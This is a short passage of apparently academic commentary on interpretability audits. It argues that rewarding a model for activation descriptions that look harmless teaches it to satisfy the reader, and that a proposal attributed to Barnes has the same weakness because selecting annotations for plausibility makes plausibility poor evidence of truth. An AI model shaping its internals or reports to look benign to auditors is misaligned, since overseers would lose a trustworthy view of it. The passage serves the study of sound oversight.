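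The commentary warns against rewarding models for activations whose descriptions look harmless, because this would train them to satisfy the reader and make the descriptions less useful for audits. Barnes's proposal has a similar problem because its objective rewards annotations that look plausible to people. This helps to rule out absurd ones, such as a husky detector that depends only on snow. But once a search has selected annotations for plausibility, their plausibility is much weaker evidence that they are true.
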